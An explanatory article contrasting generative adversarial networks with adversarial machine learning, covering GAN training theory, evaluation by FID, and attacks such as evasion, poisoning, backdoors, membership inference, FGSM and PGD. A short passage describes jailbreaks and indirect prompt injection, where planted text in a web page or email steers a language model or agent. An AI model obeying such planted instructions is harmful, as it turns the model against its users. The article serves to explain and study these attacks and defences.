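# Generative adversarial networks and adversarial machine learning: how they differ and why they are confused

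## Two lines of research that share the word "adversarial"

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a way of training a machine-learning model to produce realistic data, such as photographs of people who don't exist. It consists of two neural networks with opposed objectives. The generator turns random noise into synthetic samples, and the discriminator estimates whether a sample is real or generated. Adversarial machine learning, in its usual sense, is the study of attacks on learned systems and defences against them. For example, a spammer might reword a message until a filter lets it through. The adversary in a GAN is a component that the developer builds on purpose, while the adversary in adversarial machine learning is someone with their own aims whom the developer wants to keep out. Some authors also use "adversarial machine learning" more broadly for any learning with competing players,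 which would include GANs. Here the term has its narrower sense.

### Classifiers, generative models, losses and gradients

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or legitimate. A generative model produces new text, images or other data that resemble the data it was trained on. A GAN contains both a generative model, called the generator, and a classifier, called the discriminator, which labels data as "real" or "generated".

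Both kinds of model are mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called weights. To train a model, a developer needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired one. Training changes the weights, usually in many small steps, to lower the loss. The direction of each step comes from the gradient, a list of slopes, one for every number that could change. Each slope measures how fast the loss rises as that number increases while the others stay fixed. A small step along the gradient raises the loss, so training moves the weights in the opposite direction to lower it.

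Under this definition, the numbers to change can be either the model's weights or the numbers that make up the input. *Generative Adversarial Networks*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, introduces attacks on classifiers by computing the gradient with respect to the input example instead of the weights.

A toy spam filter illustrates the difference. Suppose it counts the suspicious words in a message, x₁, and the ordinary words common in office mail, x₂. It computes a score, s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and converts it into a probability that the message is spam, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If the weights are (0.5, −0.5) and a spam message contains three suspicious words and one ordinary word, the score is 1 and p is about 0.73. The standard loss for a spam message is −log p, which is about 0.31 here.

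The gradient of this loss with respect to the weights is (p − 1) times the input, or −0.27 × (3, 1) = (−0.81, −0.27). Both entries are negative, so increasing both weights lowers the loss. If the developer takes one training step by raising each weight by half the size of its gradient entry, the weights become roughly (0.90, −0.37), and the filter now gives the same message a spam probability of 0.91.

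With the weights back at (0.5, −0.5) and held fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to the message is (p − 1) times the weights, or −0.27 × (0.5, −0.5) = (−0.13, +0.13). The loss goes up if the message has fewer suspicious words or more ordinary ones. A spammer needs the suspicious words for the sales pitch, but can add four ordinary words without changing it. This lowers the score to −1 and the spam probability to 0.27, so the message reaches the inbox.

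The model and the loss are the same in both calculations. The developer used one gradient to improve the filter, and the spammer used the other to get past it. For a large network the arithmetic is longer, but the same software computes either gradient, which is why anyone who holds a copy of an ordinary neural network also holds a tool for attacking it. (GAN training needs both as well: the slopes at the discriminator's input pass back to the generator's weights.)

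Images work the same way, with pixels in place of word counts. In one experiment that Oh describes, researchers start with random noise and take a single gradient step on the pixels. The classifier often assigns the result a confident label. It labels some of these images "airplane" with more than 50% confidence, although they still look like noise to a person.

### Attacks came first

The study of attacks is about ten years older than the GAN, or twenty-six years older on the most generous count. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), supports the longer count by tracing evasion (altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it) back to work by Michael Kearns and Ming Li in 1988. That starting point is slightly odd, because Kearns and Li studied malicious errors in training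 examples, which is closer to what the taxonomy calls poisoning.

The first practical cases involved spam filters. In January 2004 John Graham-Cumming showed at a conference at MIT that one machine-learning spam filter could be used to defeat another, by learning which words to add to a message so that the second filter would pass it. In the same year Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues published "Adversarial Classification", on fooling spam filters built from linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as the toy filter does. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek published further attacks on such filters in 2005 (the NIST taxonomy lists both papers under 2004). Vassilev and colleagues date the first attack on the training process to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and the next to 2008, against a spam filter.

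Two papers in 2013 largely ended many researchers' hope that non-linear models would withstand attacks better than linear ones. Working independently, Battista Biggio and colleagues and Christian Szegedy and colleagues treated the attack as an optimisation problem and used gradients to solve it. Biggio's group attacked classifiers that separate malicious from benign inputs. They searched for the change to a malicious input that would lower its "malicious" score as far as possible, so that the model would be wrong with high confidence. They ran the attack on linear classifiers, support vector machines (models that separate two classes with a boundary) and small neural networks.

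Szegedy's group worked on deep networks that classify images. They looked for the smallest change to an image, measured as the Euclidean distance between the old pixels and the new, that would make the network output a label of the attacker's choice. The changes they found were too small for people to see. The group coined the term "adversarial example" for such inputs, and it now covers any input that someone has altered or chosen so that a trained model gives a wrong output.

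The second result was so striking because the change was invisible. Anyone can read a spammer's padding, and it is not very surprising that words can fool a filter that counts words. But an image classifier could change its answer over a difference no person could notice, which suggested that these networks were relying on something other than what people see in a picture.

Ian Goodfellow was one of Szegedy's co-authors. In June 2014 he and colleagues at the Université de Montréal published the first paper on GANs, which was about training a generative model and did not involve an attacker. Later that year he co-wrote a paper on the fast gradient sign method, which makes adversarial examples in one step. Attacks on spam filters preceded GANs by a decade, but the phrases "adversarial example" and "generative adversarial network" entered the literature within about six months of each other.

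### What adversarial machine learning covers

The field has grown a great deal since. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers posted to the main preprint server between 2021 and July 2024, and their taxonomy is the closest thing the field has to an official one. An early draft, from October 2019, described the field as concerned with designing learning algorithms that can resist security challenges (NIST, 2019). NIST issued a fuller set of voluntary guidelines in January 2024 and finalised the present edition in March 2025. The publication page lists no newer edition, but it records a corrected file dated 1 April 2025 and an error in the index of attacks, noted on 3 June 2025, that NIST may fix in a later revision.

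Under the 2025 definition, adversarial machine learning studies attacks that "exploit the statistical, data-based nature of ML systems" and how to design systems that withstand them, a property known as robustness. Breaking into the server that hosts a model is excluded because it is ordinary cybersecurity. Mistakes that a model makes without anyone trying to cause them are flaws, but they are also outside the scope of the taxonomy.

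Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal, using main categories borrowed from computer security. An attack on availability stops other people from using the system, an attack on integrity makes the system produce outputs that serve the attacker, and an attack on privacy extracts information about the training data or the model. They also sort attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, its architecture and how any defences work. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries and see the answers. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. White-box access is a strong assumption, but researchers make it because it tests a system against the worst case and because black-box attackers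 are more effective than one might expect. According to the taxonomy, recent black-box techniques can find an adversarial example with fewer than 1,000 queries.

For predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast, there are three main families of attack.

**Evasion** happens after training, when the attacker controls an input, as the toy spammer did. It also happens outside the laboratory. ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. Researchers also examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation. This is some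 evidence that real attackers do not use gradients, but it is limited because the samples excluded any attack that made the detector confident in a wrong answer.

**Poisoning** happens during training, when the attacker controls some of the data, or sometimes the model's weights or code. In the 2008 attack on spam filters, Blaine Nelson and colleagues wrote "spam" that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on these messages learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and becomes useless because it blocks mail that people want. A backdoor is a more selective form of poisoning. In 2017 Tianyu Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The resulting classifier assigned any image with the patch to that class. To use a backdoor, the attacker has to alter the training data and later add a trigger, such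 as this patch, to an input.

**Privacy attacks** extract information from a model without changing it. Membership inference attempts to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. Because training lowers the loss on the training examples, a record with an unusually low loss was probably one of them, and a simple threshold on the loss is among the most efficient and widely used methods. If the training set came from a medical study of patients with a rare disease, learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Other privacy attacks reconstruct training data, infer general facts about it, or copy the model. An attacker can then use the copy for white-box attacks on the original.

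Vassilev and colleagues treat generative AI separately. Poisoning and model extraction carry over, but they add a fourth aim to the other three. They call it misuse, which means getting a system to do what its owner has tried to prevent, such as giving dangerous instructions. Earlier editions called this abuse. Vassilev told SC Media, in *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, that the new name was meant to cover a wider range of exploits and to match other standards. A jailbreak is an attempt at misuse that uses a prompt to get around the owner's restrictions.

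Language models also have a weakness with no real counterpart in the toy spam filter. They receive instructions and data together as one stretch of text, so a command hidden in a web page or an email can take effect when a model reads it. The taxonomy calls this indirect prompt injection. Unlike in a jailbreak, the attacker is a third party who plants the text, and the victim is often the model's user. The danger grows when the model is part of an agent, a program that can run code or send messages, because the planted text may then lead to actions. In March 2025, the taxonomy described research on the security of agents as still in its early stages.

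Apart from the references, Vassilev and colleagues mention GANs only in the glossary and at two points in the main text. The glossary describes a GAN as two neural networks in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, that learns to generate new data with the same statistics as the training set. In the main text, they list GANs as a type of generative AI, beside diffusion models and the transformers behind chatbots. The pages on privacy also include GANs among the models on which researchers have carried out property inference, an attack that recovers facts about a training set as a whole, such as the share of examples with some sensitive attribute. Vassilev and colleagues never count the contest between generator and discriminator as an attack, and people who study attacks see a GAN mainly as one more kind of model that somebody might target.

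## How a GAN is trained

A generative model needs some measure of how far its output is from real data, and for photographs there is no obvious one. In May 2014 some of Goodfellow's fellow students in Montréal were trying to design a measure by hand. They planned to compare the average brightness of real and generated photos, then the correlation between every pair of pixels, then the product of every three pixels. Even a tiny image of a thousand pixels has about 166 million triplets, too many for the graphics cards of the time. Goodfellow told Bauman (2025), in *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, that he suggested letting a second neural network learn which features to check, perhaps a thousand of them. His friends objected that one network was hard enough to train without a second one in its inner loop. He went home and tried it anyway, using code from an earlier paper, and got recognisable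 handwritten digits on the first run. He calls this incredibly lucky, and he is probably right, given the trouble other people later had with GANs.

### Noise in, probability out

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, write the generator as a function, G. It takes noise, z, a list of random numbers from a simple fixed distribution such as a bell curve, and outputs a sample, G(z), which for images is a list of pixel values. The same z always gives the same image, so all the variety in the output comes from the noise. G maps many values of z to some images and few or none to others, which defines a probability distribution over images, p_g. Nobody can write p_g as a formula, but anyone with the generator can draw samples from it. Training aims to make p_g equal to p_data, the distribution that the real examples come from.

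D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image x is real. Its loss is the one from the toy spam filter, with "real" in place of "spam". Goodfellow and colleagues combine the aims of the two networks in a single quantity, the value function:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here E is the average over real examples x in the first term and over noise z in the second, and the logarithms are natural. Neither term can exceed zero. The first is near zero when D gives real images probabilities near 1, and the second when D gives generated images probabilities near 0. A perfect discriminator would score 0, while one that always outputs ½ would score −log 4, or about −1.386.

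Training the discriminator raises V and training the generator lowers it, so the goal is a minimax one, to find the G that minimises the largest V any D can reach. The generator can affect only the second term of V, because the first is computed only on real data.

### The alternating updates

In principle one could train the discriminator to its best possible state before every change to the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this because it would take far too much computation and because, with a limited set of real images, the discriminator would overfit, meaning that it would memorise quirks of those images. Their Algorithm 1 alternates instead:

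1. Draw a batch of m noise vectors and a batch of m real examples.
2. Run the noise through the generator, run all the images through the discriminator, and move the discriminator's weights a small step along the gradient of V, which raises it.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until the discriminator has had k updates.
4. Draw m new noise vectors and move the generator's weights a small step against the gradient of log(1 − D(G(z))), which lowers V.

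They used k = 1, the cheapest choice, so the networks simply took turns.

In step 4 the discriminator's weights stay fixed. The software computes the gradient with respect to the pixels of the generated image, as the spammer did with the message, and carries it back through the generator to the generator's weights. The update changes those weights rather than the current image, so it affects every image the generator produces afterwards.

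The generator never receives a real image during training and learns about the data only through the discriminator's gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a possible advantage in this, because pieces of the training images are not copied directly into the generator's weights. After training, the developer can discard the discriminator and produce each new image with a single pass through the generator.

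### What the generator is minimising

The case for this procedure rests on a short proof. Fix the generator and consider a single image x. Its contribution to V is p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)). If a and b stand for the two probabilities and y for the discriminator's answer, this is a log y + b log(1 − y). The slope with respect to y is a/y − b/(1 − y), which is zero when y = a/(a + b). So the best possible discriminator is

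D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

If an image is three times as common in the data as in the generator's output, the ideal discriminator assigns a probability of ¾ that it came from the data. The discriminator's output therefore reflects how common an image is in one source relative to the other, which is not quite the same as how realistic it looks.

The next step is to put D* back into V. The result, C(G), depends only on the generator:

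C(G) = E[log(p_data / (p_data + p_g))] + E[log(p_g / (p_data + p_g))]

with the first average over real data and the second over generated data. To interpret this, one needs a way to compare two distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from Q to P is the average, over samples from P, of log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero only when the distributions are the same. It has two awkward properties, though: swapping P and Q changes the answer, and it is infinite if P produces anything that Q never does. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both by comparing each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

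JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

The JSD ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to log 2, or about 0.693, for distributions that never produce the same thing. One can read it as the average amount of information a single sample gives about which distribution it came from.

In C(G), the sum p_data + p_g is twice the average M. Taking the factor of 2 out of each logarithm leaves −log 2 twice, which makes −log 4, and the two remaining averages are the KL divergences to M. Hence

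C(G) = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_data, p_g)

The JSD is never negative and is zero only when the distributions match, so the minimum of C(G) is −log 4, which the generator reaches only if p_g equals p_data. Against an ideal discriminator, a generator that lowers V therefore brings its output closer to the real distribution, as measured by the JSD.

### A GAN for coin flips

Suppose the training data are flips of a fair coin, so p_data = (0.5, 0.5) for heads and tails, and the generator produces heads 90% of the time, so p_g = (0.9, 0.1). The best discriminator gives heads a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 0.357, of being real, and tails 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.833. Heads get the lower probability because the generator produces them too often, even though each one looks exactly like a real flip.

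The value of the game is

0.5 log 0.357 + 0.5 log 0.833 + 0.9 log 0.643 + 0.1 log 0.167 ≈ −1.183

which is 0.203 above −log 4. The JSD is half of that, about 0.102 nats (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits). Computing the JSD directly gives the same number. The average distribution M is (0.7, 0.3), the two KL divergences to it are 0.087 and 0.116, and their mean is 0.102.

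If the generator learns to produce heads and tails equally often, the best discriminator gives each a ½ probability of being real. The value falls to −1.386 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) to zero. Because the discriminator's output is the same for both, it no longer pushes the generator towards either side, and training can stop.

### Where practice departs from the proof

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that p_g, the distribution of the generator's samples, converges to the distribution of the real data under three assumptions. Both networks must have enough capacity, the discriminator must reach its optimum after every change to the generator, and each update must improve p_g itself. In practice, developers can only adjust the generator's weights, which affect p_g in complicated ways, and they train the discriminator for one small step between generator updates instead of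 to its optimum. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this gap but went ahead, mainly because neural networks usually work well without theoretical guarantees.

At the start of training, generated images look nothing like real ones, and the discriminator might give one a probability of only 0.01 of being real. As in the spam filter, D comes from a raw score, s. The slope of the generator's loss, log(1 − D), with respect to s is −D, or −0.01 here, so the loss is nearly flat, or saturated, when the generator has most to learn. The 2014 paper's remedy is to have the generator minimise −log D(G(z)) instead. The slope of this loss is −(1 − D), or −0.99, which is 99 times as steep. Most later GANs use this non-saturating loss or a relative of it. The two networks are still trained to push D's output on generated images in opposite directions, but their losses no longer add up to zero, and the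 result about the JSD no longer describes the generator's training.

Mode collapse is a different failure, in which the generator produces only a narrow range of outputs. The 2014 paper calls it "the Helvetica scenario" and warns that it can happen if the generator trains too much without an update to the discriminator. In the coin example, the generator needs only a small shift towards tails. But if the discriminator is frozen at 0.357 for heads and 0.833 for tails, it scores tails higher however many there are, so the generator's best response is to produce tails every time. Barnett (2018) proved in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* that, under mild conditions, an optimal generator trained against any fixed discriminator sends every noise input to a point where the discriminator's score is highest.

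| Generator's output (heads, tails) | Best discriminator (heads, tails) | Value | JSD in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.357, 0.833 | −1.183 | 0.102 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1.386 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0.333 | −0.955 | 0.216 |

The generator has doubled its distance from the data by producing only tails. The updated discriminator then favours heads, so the generator can switch to producing only heads, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. Barnett reproduces an experiment by Luke Metz and colleagues in which a small neural network cycled in this way. The data formed several clusters, and the generator produced one cluster at a time, moving on whenever the discriminator learned to reject it.

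The cycling is one case of a wider instability. Training an ordinary classifier minimizes a fixed loss function, so the developer can track progress by watching the loss fall. In a GAN, each update to one network changes the other network's loss function. A falling loss may therefore only mean that the other network got worse, and small updates that each seem reasonable can lead both networks in circles or away from the solution.

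### The Wasserstein loss and gradient penalties

Some researchers blamed the JSD for part of the trouble. If real data always takes the value 0 and a generator always outputs some other number, θ, the two never produce the same value, and the JSD is log 2 whatever θ is. It therefore stays the same when θ moves from 100 to 0.001, even though the generator's output is now much closer to the real data. Photographs come close to this situation because they fill only a very small part of the space of possible pixel values, and an untrained generator's output will mostly fall outside it.

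*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaced the JSD with the Wasserstein distance, or earth-mover distance. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) informally describes this as the minimum cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability, where cost is the amount moved times the distance it travels. In the example with θ, the distance is |θ|, which shrinks steadily as the generator improves. For the biased coin, if heads and tails are one unit apart, at least 0.4 of the probability must move from heads to tails, so the distance is 0.4.

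Searching through every transport plan for a set of images is infeasible, but the Wasserstein distance can be expressed another way. By a theorem called the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, it equals the largest possible difference between a function f's average on real data and its average on generated data, provided the slope of f never exceeds 1 (a Lipschitz constraint). The discriminator serves as f, so it outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability, and the loss no longer contains logarithms. Arjovsky and colleagues call it a critic because it no longer classifies anything. The slope limit is essential because the critic could otherwise increase the difference without bound by scaling up its scores.

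To enforce the limit, Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every weight of the critic to the range from −0.01 to 0.01 after each update, which they called "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". If the range is too wide, the critic takes a long time to train, and if it is too narrow, the gradients can vanish in a deep network. They kept clipping because it was simple and already performed well. They also updated the critic five times for each generator update.

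Gulrajani and colleagues replaced the clipping with a gradient penalty, a term added to the critic's loss that grows as the slope of the critic's score with respect to its input moves away from 1. They measure the slope at points on the lines between real and generated samples. Gradient penalties remained in use with other losses. *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) notes that they also work well with the original GAN loss, where they act roughly like adding noise to the samples.

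Still, *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) explains a flaw in using a target slope of 1. If the generator already matches the data perfectly, any slope in the discriminator will push the generator away from the solution, so the slope there should be zero. The paper uses two penalties with that target. R1 is proportional to the average squared slope of D at real examples, and R2 is the same quantity at generated ones. The paper proves that its loss converges with either penalty if training begins close enough to the solution. Real training begins far from the solution, so the proof doesn't guarantee convergence in practice.

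Huang and colleagues also use a relativistic loss, an idea from Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, which depends on the difference between the discriminator's score for a generated image and its score for a real image paired with it. In the original game, one boundary can separate all the real images from all the generated ones, and the generator can succeed by moving all its images just across that boundary at the nearest point. With the relativistic loss, the generator has to do well near every part of the data.

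A test of this used a dataset of stacked handwritten digits with exactly 1,000 distinct combinations, which made it possible to count how many the generator had learned. With R1 alone, training broke down under both the original and the relativistic loss. In both cases the slope of D on generated images, which R1 does not penalize, exploded. With both penalties, training was stable, and the generator learned 693 of the combinations under the original loss and all 1,000 under the relativistic loss. This is good evidence that the penalties and the relativistic loss solve separate problems, although the networks were small and the images simple.

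### How FID measures quality

Real photographs have no list of combinations to check against, so GAN researchers needed another way to score a generator. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues placed a small bell curve around each generated sample and computed how probable the test images were under the resulting distribution. Their GAN scored higher than the best earlier model on handwritten digits (225 against 214) and slightly lower than the best one on faces (2,057 against 2,110). They warned that the method's scores vary a good deal and that it performs badly on data with many dimensions, but said they knew of no better method.

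The usual measure now is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. To compute it, one takes a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones, typically 50,000, and runs both through Inception, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The classifier's label doesn't matter here. FID uses the 2,048 numbers in a late layer of the network, which describe the image's content. It summarises each set by the mean of these numbers, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which records how much they vary and how they vary together. Then

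FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. This is the square of a Wasserstein distance, of a slightly different type from the one above, between two bell-shaped distributions with those means and covariances. For a single feature it reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. A generator with the right average but half the right spread, say 0.5 in place of 1, would score 0.25, so FID penalises a lack of variety as well as poor realism. Lower is better, and zero means that the two summaries agree. Scores on different datasets are not comparable.

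R3GAN, the GAN that Huang and colleagues built with their new loss, scored 2.75 by this measure on a standard set of face photographs at 256 × 256 pixels, where lower is better. StyleGAN2, the Nvidia GAN they started from, scored 3.78, and a diffusion model that needs 200 passes through its network scored 4.98. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the architecture. In shorter training runs, StyleGAN2 without its many tricks scored 12.46. The new loss lowered that only to 11.65, and modern network designs then lowered it to 7.05. Huang and colleagues would answer that the stable loss made the changes to the architecture possible, which is plausible. They had not tested R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or on generating pictures from text.

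Earlier research found that putting a classifier trained on ImageNet in the discriminator improves FID, which also uses one, without making the images look better to people. This affects some of the best scores, including StyleGAN-XL's 2.19 on the same faces, so Huang and colleagues list such models separately. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) similarly criticizes any score that relies on one network, and instead averages a distance over 14 networks.

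### Where GANs stand now

Diffusion models have taken over as the leading image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates a picture by starting with pure noise and cleaning it up over tens or hundreds of steps. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) dates their dominance to 2020. Goodfellow's explanation, in his conversation with Bauman, is that his friends in 2014 had a point: training a second network inside the loop is a large part of why GANs are no longer the state of the art, and the methods that replaced them avoid that complication. He added that GANs "haven't totally died", because many image generators still use adversarial training as a component. (He means training against a discriminator, not the defence against adversarial examples that goes by the same name.)

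Developers still use discriminators mainly to make generation faster. A GAN makes an image in one pass, whereas a diffusion model may take several minutes to produce a few seconds of high-resolution video on a top-end graphics processor. Many developers therefore compress a finished diffusion model into one that needs only a few steps. Simple methods train the fast model to copy the slow one's output, but with very few steps the results are blurry. Adding a discriminator to the training counters this, because it rejects images that are blurrier than real ones.

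Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, applied this approach at a very large scale. They began with a diffusion model of 8 billion weights that makes both images and video, and first converted it into a one-step generator with blurry output. They then trained this generator on real images and videos against a discriminator of the same size, built from the original diffusion model. Together the two have about 16 billion weights, which Lin and colleagues suggest may make this one of the largest GANs ever reported. The generator can produce two seconds of video at 1280 × 720 pixels in a single step.

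Lin and colleagues also needed a gradient penalty. The software for training such large networks could not compute R1, which requires the gradient of a gradient, so they approximated it. They added a little random noise to each real example and penalised the discriminator for any change in its output. Without this penalty, the discriminator soon separated real from generated examples perfectly, its loss fell to zero, and the generator collapsed, producing only blocks of flat colour.

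Human raters compared the GAN's one-step images with the original model's 25-step images, and each score is the share of comparisons the GAN won minus the share it lost. The GAN scored +37% on visual fidelity (texture, colour and realism), but −13% on whether objects and bodies had the right structure and −8% on matching the text prompt. For video, its structural score was −38.5%. Lin and colleagues suspect that a one-step generator lacks the capacity to switch sharply between different kinds of output. They also found FID and similar automatic scores less reliable than the raters. *SeedVR2* (2025) used nearly the same method, including the approximate R1 penalty, to restore damaged or low-quality video in one step.

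Most such systems use the discriminator alongside other losses. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, October 2026) showed that a single GAN loss and a gradient penalty were enough to turn SDXL, a widely used text-to-image diffusion model, into a one-step generator. The generator's FID was 11.03 on a standard set of captioned photographs, better than the multi-step original's. In the paper's own runs, ROAD matched the best score of a leading rival method with about a ninth of the computing time.

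The discriminator used by Li and colleagues passes each image through a fixed, pre-trained vision network, mixes the resulting features at random, and then scores the result. Earlier GANs drew this mixing once and kept it. Li and colleagues found that image quality then rose quickly, began to oscillate and slowly got worse, while the discriminator's scores for real and generated images stayed far apart. They concluded that the generator and discriminator had adapted to one particular mixing, so flaws that barely showed up in the mixed features went uncorrected. When they swapped in a new random mixing, the gap between real and generated scores fell from about 5 to about 0. That alone proves little, since most networks would fail if their inputs were scrambled in a new way. In a more convincing test, they trained simple classifiers from scratch on the mixed features. These classifiers had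 more trouble telling real from generated images under the old mixing than under a new one, as expected if the generator had learned to make images whose flaws barely showed under the old mixing. Redrawing the mixing every 5,000 steps prevented the decline.

GANs trained from scratch have improved too. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026), in *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs*, reached an FID of 1.56 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, compared with 6.95 for BigGAN, a landmark 2018 model. Their generator produces an image at several resolutions, and the discriminator judges each one separately. These versions often became different pictures, each realistic on its own, so they added a term to the training objective that keeps the versions consistent. The best diffusion model in their comparison scored 1.13, but it uses 250 steps, while their GAN uses one.

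Their lead among one-step generators was brief, if it existed at all. In the same month, *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reported 1.29 on the same benchmark. Two months later, *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* claimed the best one-step ImageNet results on its own 14-network measure, with a score of 1.30, where real images score 1. Its method uses no discriminator. It directly matches the statistics of generated and real images, much as Goodfellow's fellow students had wanted to do in 2014, but uses features from pre-trained networks.

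## How adversarial examples are found and resisted

The spammer in the toy example had only two numbers to work with. An image classifier takes in thousands, at least one for every pixel, and an attacker can slightly change all of them at once.

### A definition with a budget

Write f for a trained classifier, x for an input and y for its correct label. An attacker adds a perturbation δ, a list with one small change for every number in x. The result is an adversarial example if

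f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ is a measure of the size of the change and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed. In a targeted attack, the classifier must also output a particular wrong label. This definition is narrower than the everyday one, since it leaves out the spammer's visible padding. Most research on images uses it because it lets people compare attacks and defences on equal terms.

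Szegedy's group measured the size of a change by Euclidean distance, written ℓ2. The most common measure now is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single number. The attacker can then alter every pixel, as long as no value changes by more than ε. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers write ε as a fraction of 255. The standard values are 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a common value is 0.3 on a scale from 0 (no ink) to 1.

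The budget is a substitute for requiring that the picture still show the same thing, which nobody knows how to write as a formula. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) justified very small budgets by arguing that a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes below 1/255 if the file format discards them. The standard budgets are several times larger and are based on the assumption that people would still give the image the same label. That assumption later turned out to be wrong for some images.

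### Many small changes to a linear score

Take a linear classifier like the toy spam filter, and write its weighted sum as s = w·x. Adding δ changes the score by w·δ. To lower the score as far as the budget allows, the attacker reduces every input that has a positive weight by ε and raises every input that has a negative weight by ε. In symbols, δ = −ε sign(w), and the score falls by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

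where n is the number of inputs and m the average size of a weight.

Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, and an attacker can change each input by up to 0.01. Changing one input moves the score by at most 0.0005, but changing all of them can move it by 5. If an image has a score of +2, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.88. The attack can lower the score to −3 and the probability to 0.05.

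Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If a coin flip decides the direction of each change, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.0005 × √10,000, or 0.05, which keeps the probability between about 0.875 and 0.886. The deliberate change's effect grows with n, but the random one's grows only with √n, so a classifier can be very robust to noise and still be easy to attack.

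### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network's loss L is not linear in its input, but close to any given image one can approximate it by a straight line:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇ₓL

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the input, the one the spammer used. The right-hand side is linear in δ, so the answer from the linear case carries over. The attacker now wants to raise the loss, so the sign is positive:

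δ = ε sign(∇ₓL)

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs only one gradient per image, whereas the search that Szegedy's group used in 2013 solved a computationally intensive optimisation problem for each one. FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation exactly for a linear classifier with two classes, but for a deep network it relies on the assumption, which may not hold, that the loss is close to linear across the whole range of allowed perturbations.

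The guess was good enough to fool classifiers. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read the digits after a change of this size because the originals are almost pure black and white. On a photograph from ImageNet, a perturbation about the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image file changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time.

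A cheap attack also made a defence affordable. Adversarial training means training the model on adversarial examples as well as, or instead of, the originals. The 2014 version gave equal weight to both:

½ L(x) + ½ L(x + ε sign(∇ₓL))

The software computes new perturbations at every step, so they always target the current weights. After this training, the deeper network's error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error on ordinary digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Two control networks, trained with random noise of the same size instead of the attack, still got 86.2% and 90.4% of attacked digits wrong, which is consistent with the linear arithmetic.

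The defended network was still very confident in its wrong answers, at 81.4% on average. A bigger problem is that the test used the same one-step attack as the training, so it could not show whether the network had become robust or had only learned to handle that attack.

### Taking more than one step

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is FGSM repeated in smaller steps. The attacker

1. starts at a random point within the budget around the original image;
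2. computes the gradient there and moves every value by a small amount, α, in the direction of its sign;
3. resets any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the edge of the budget;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

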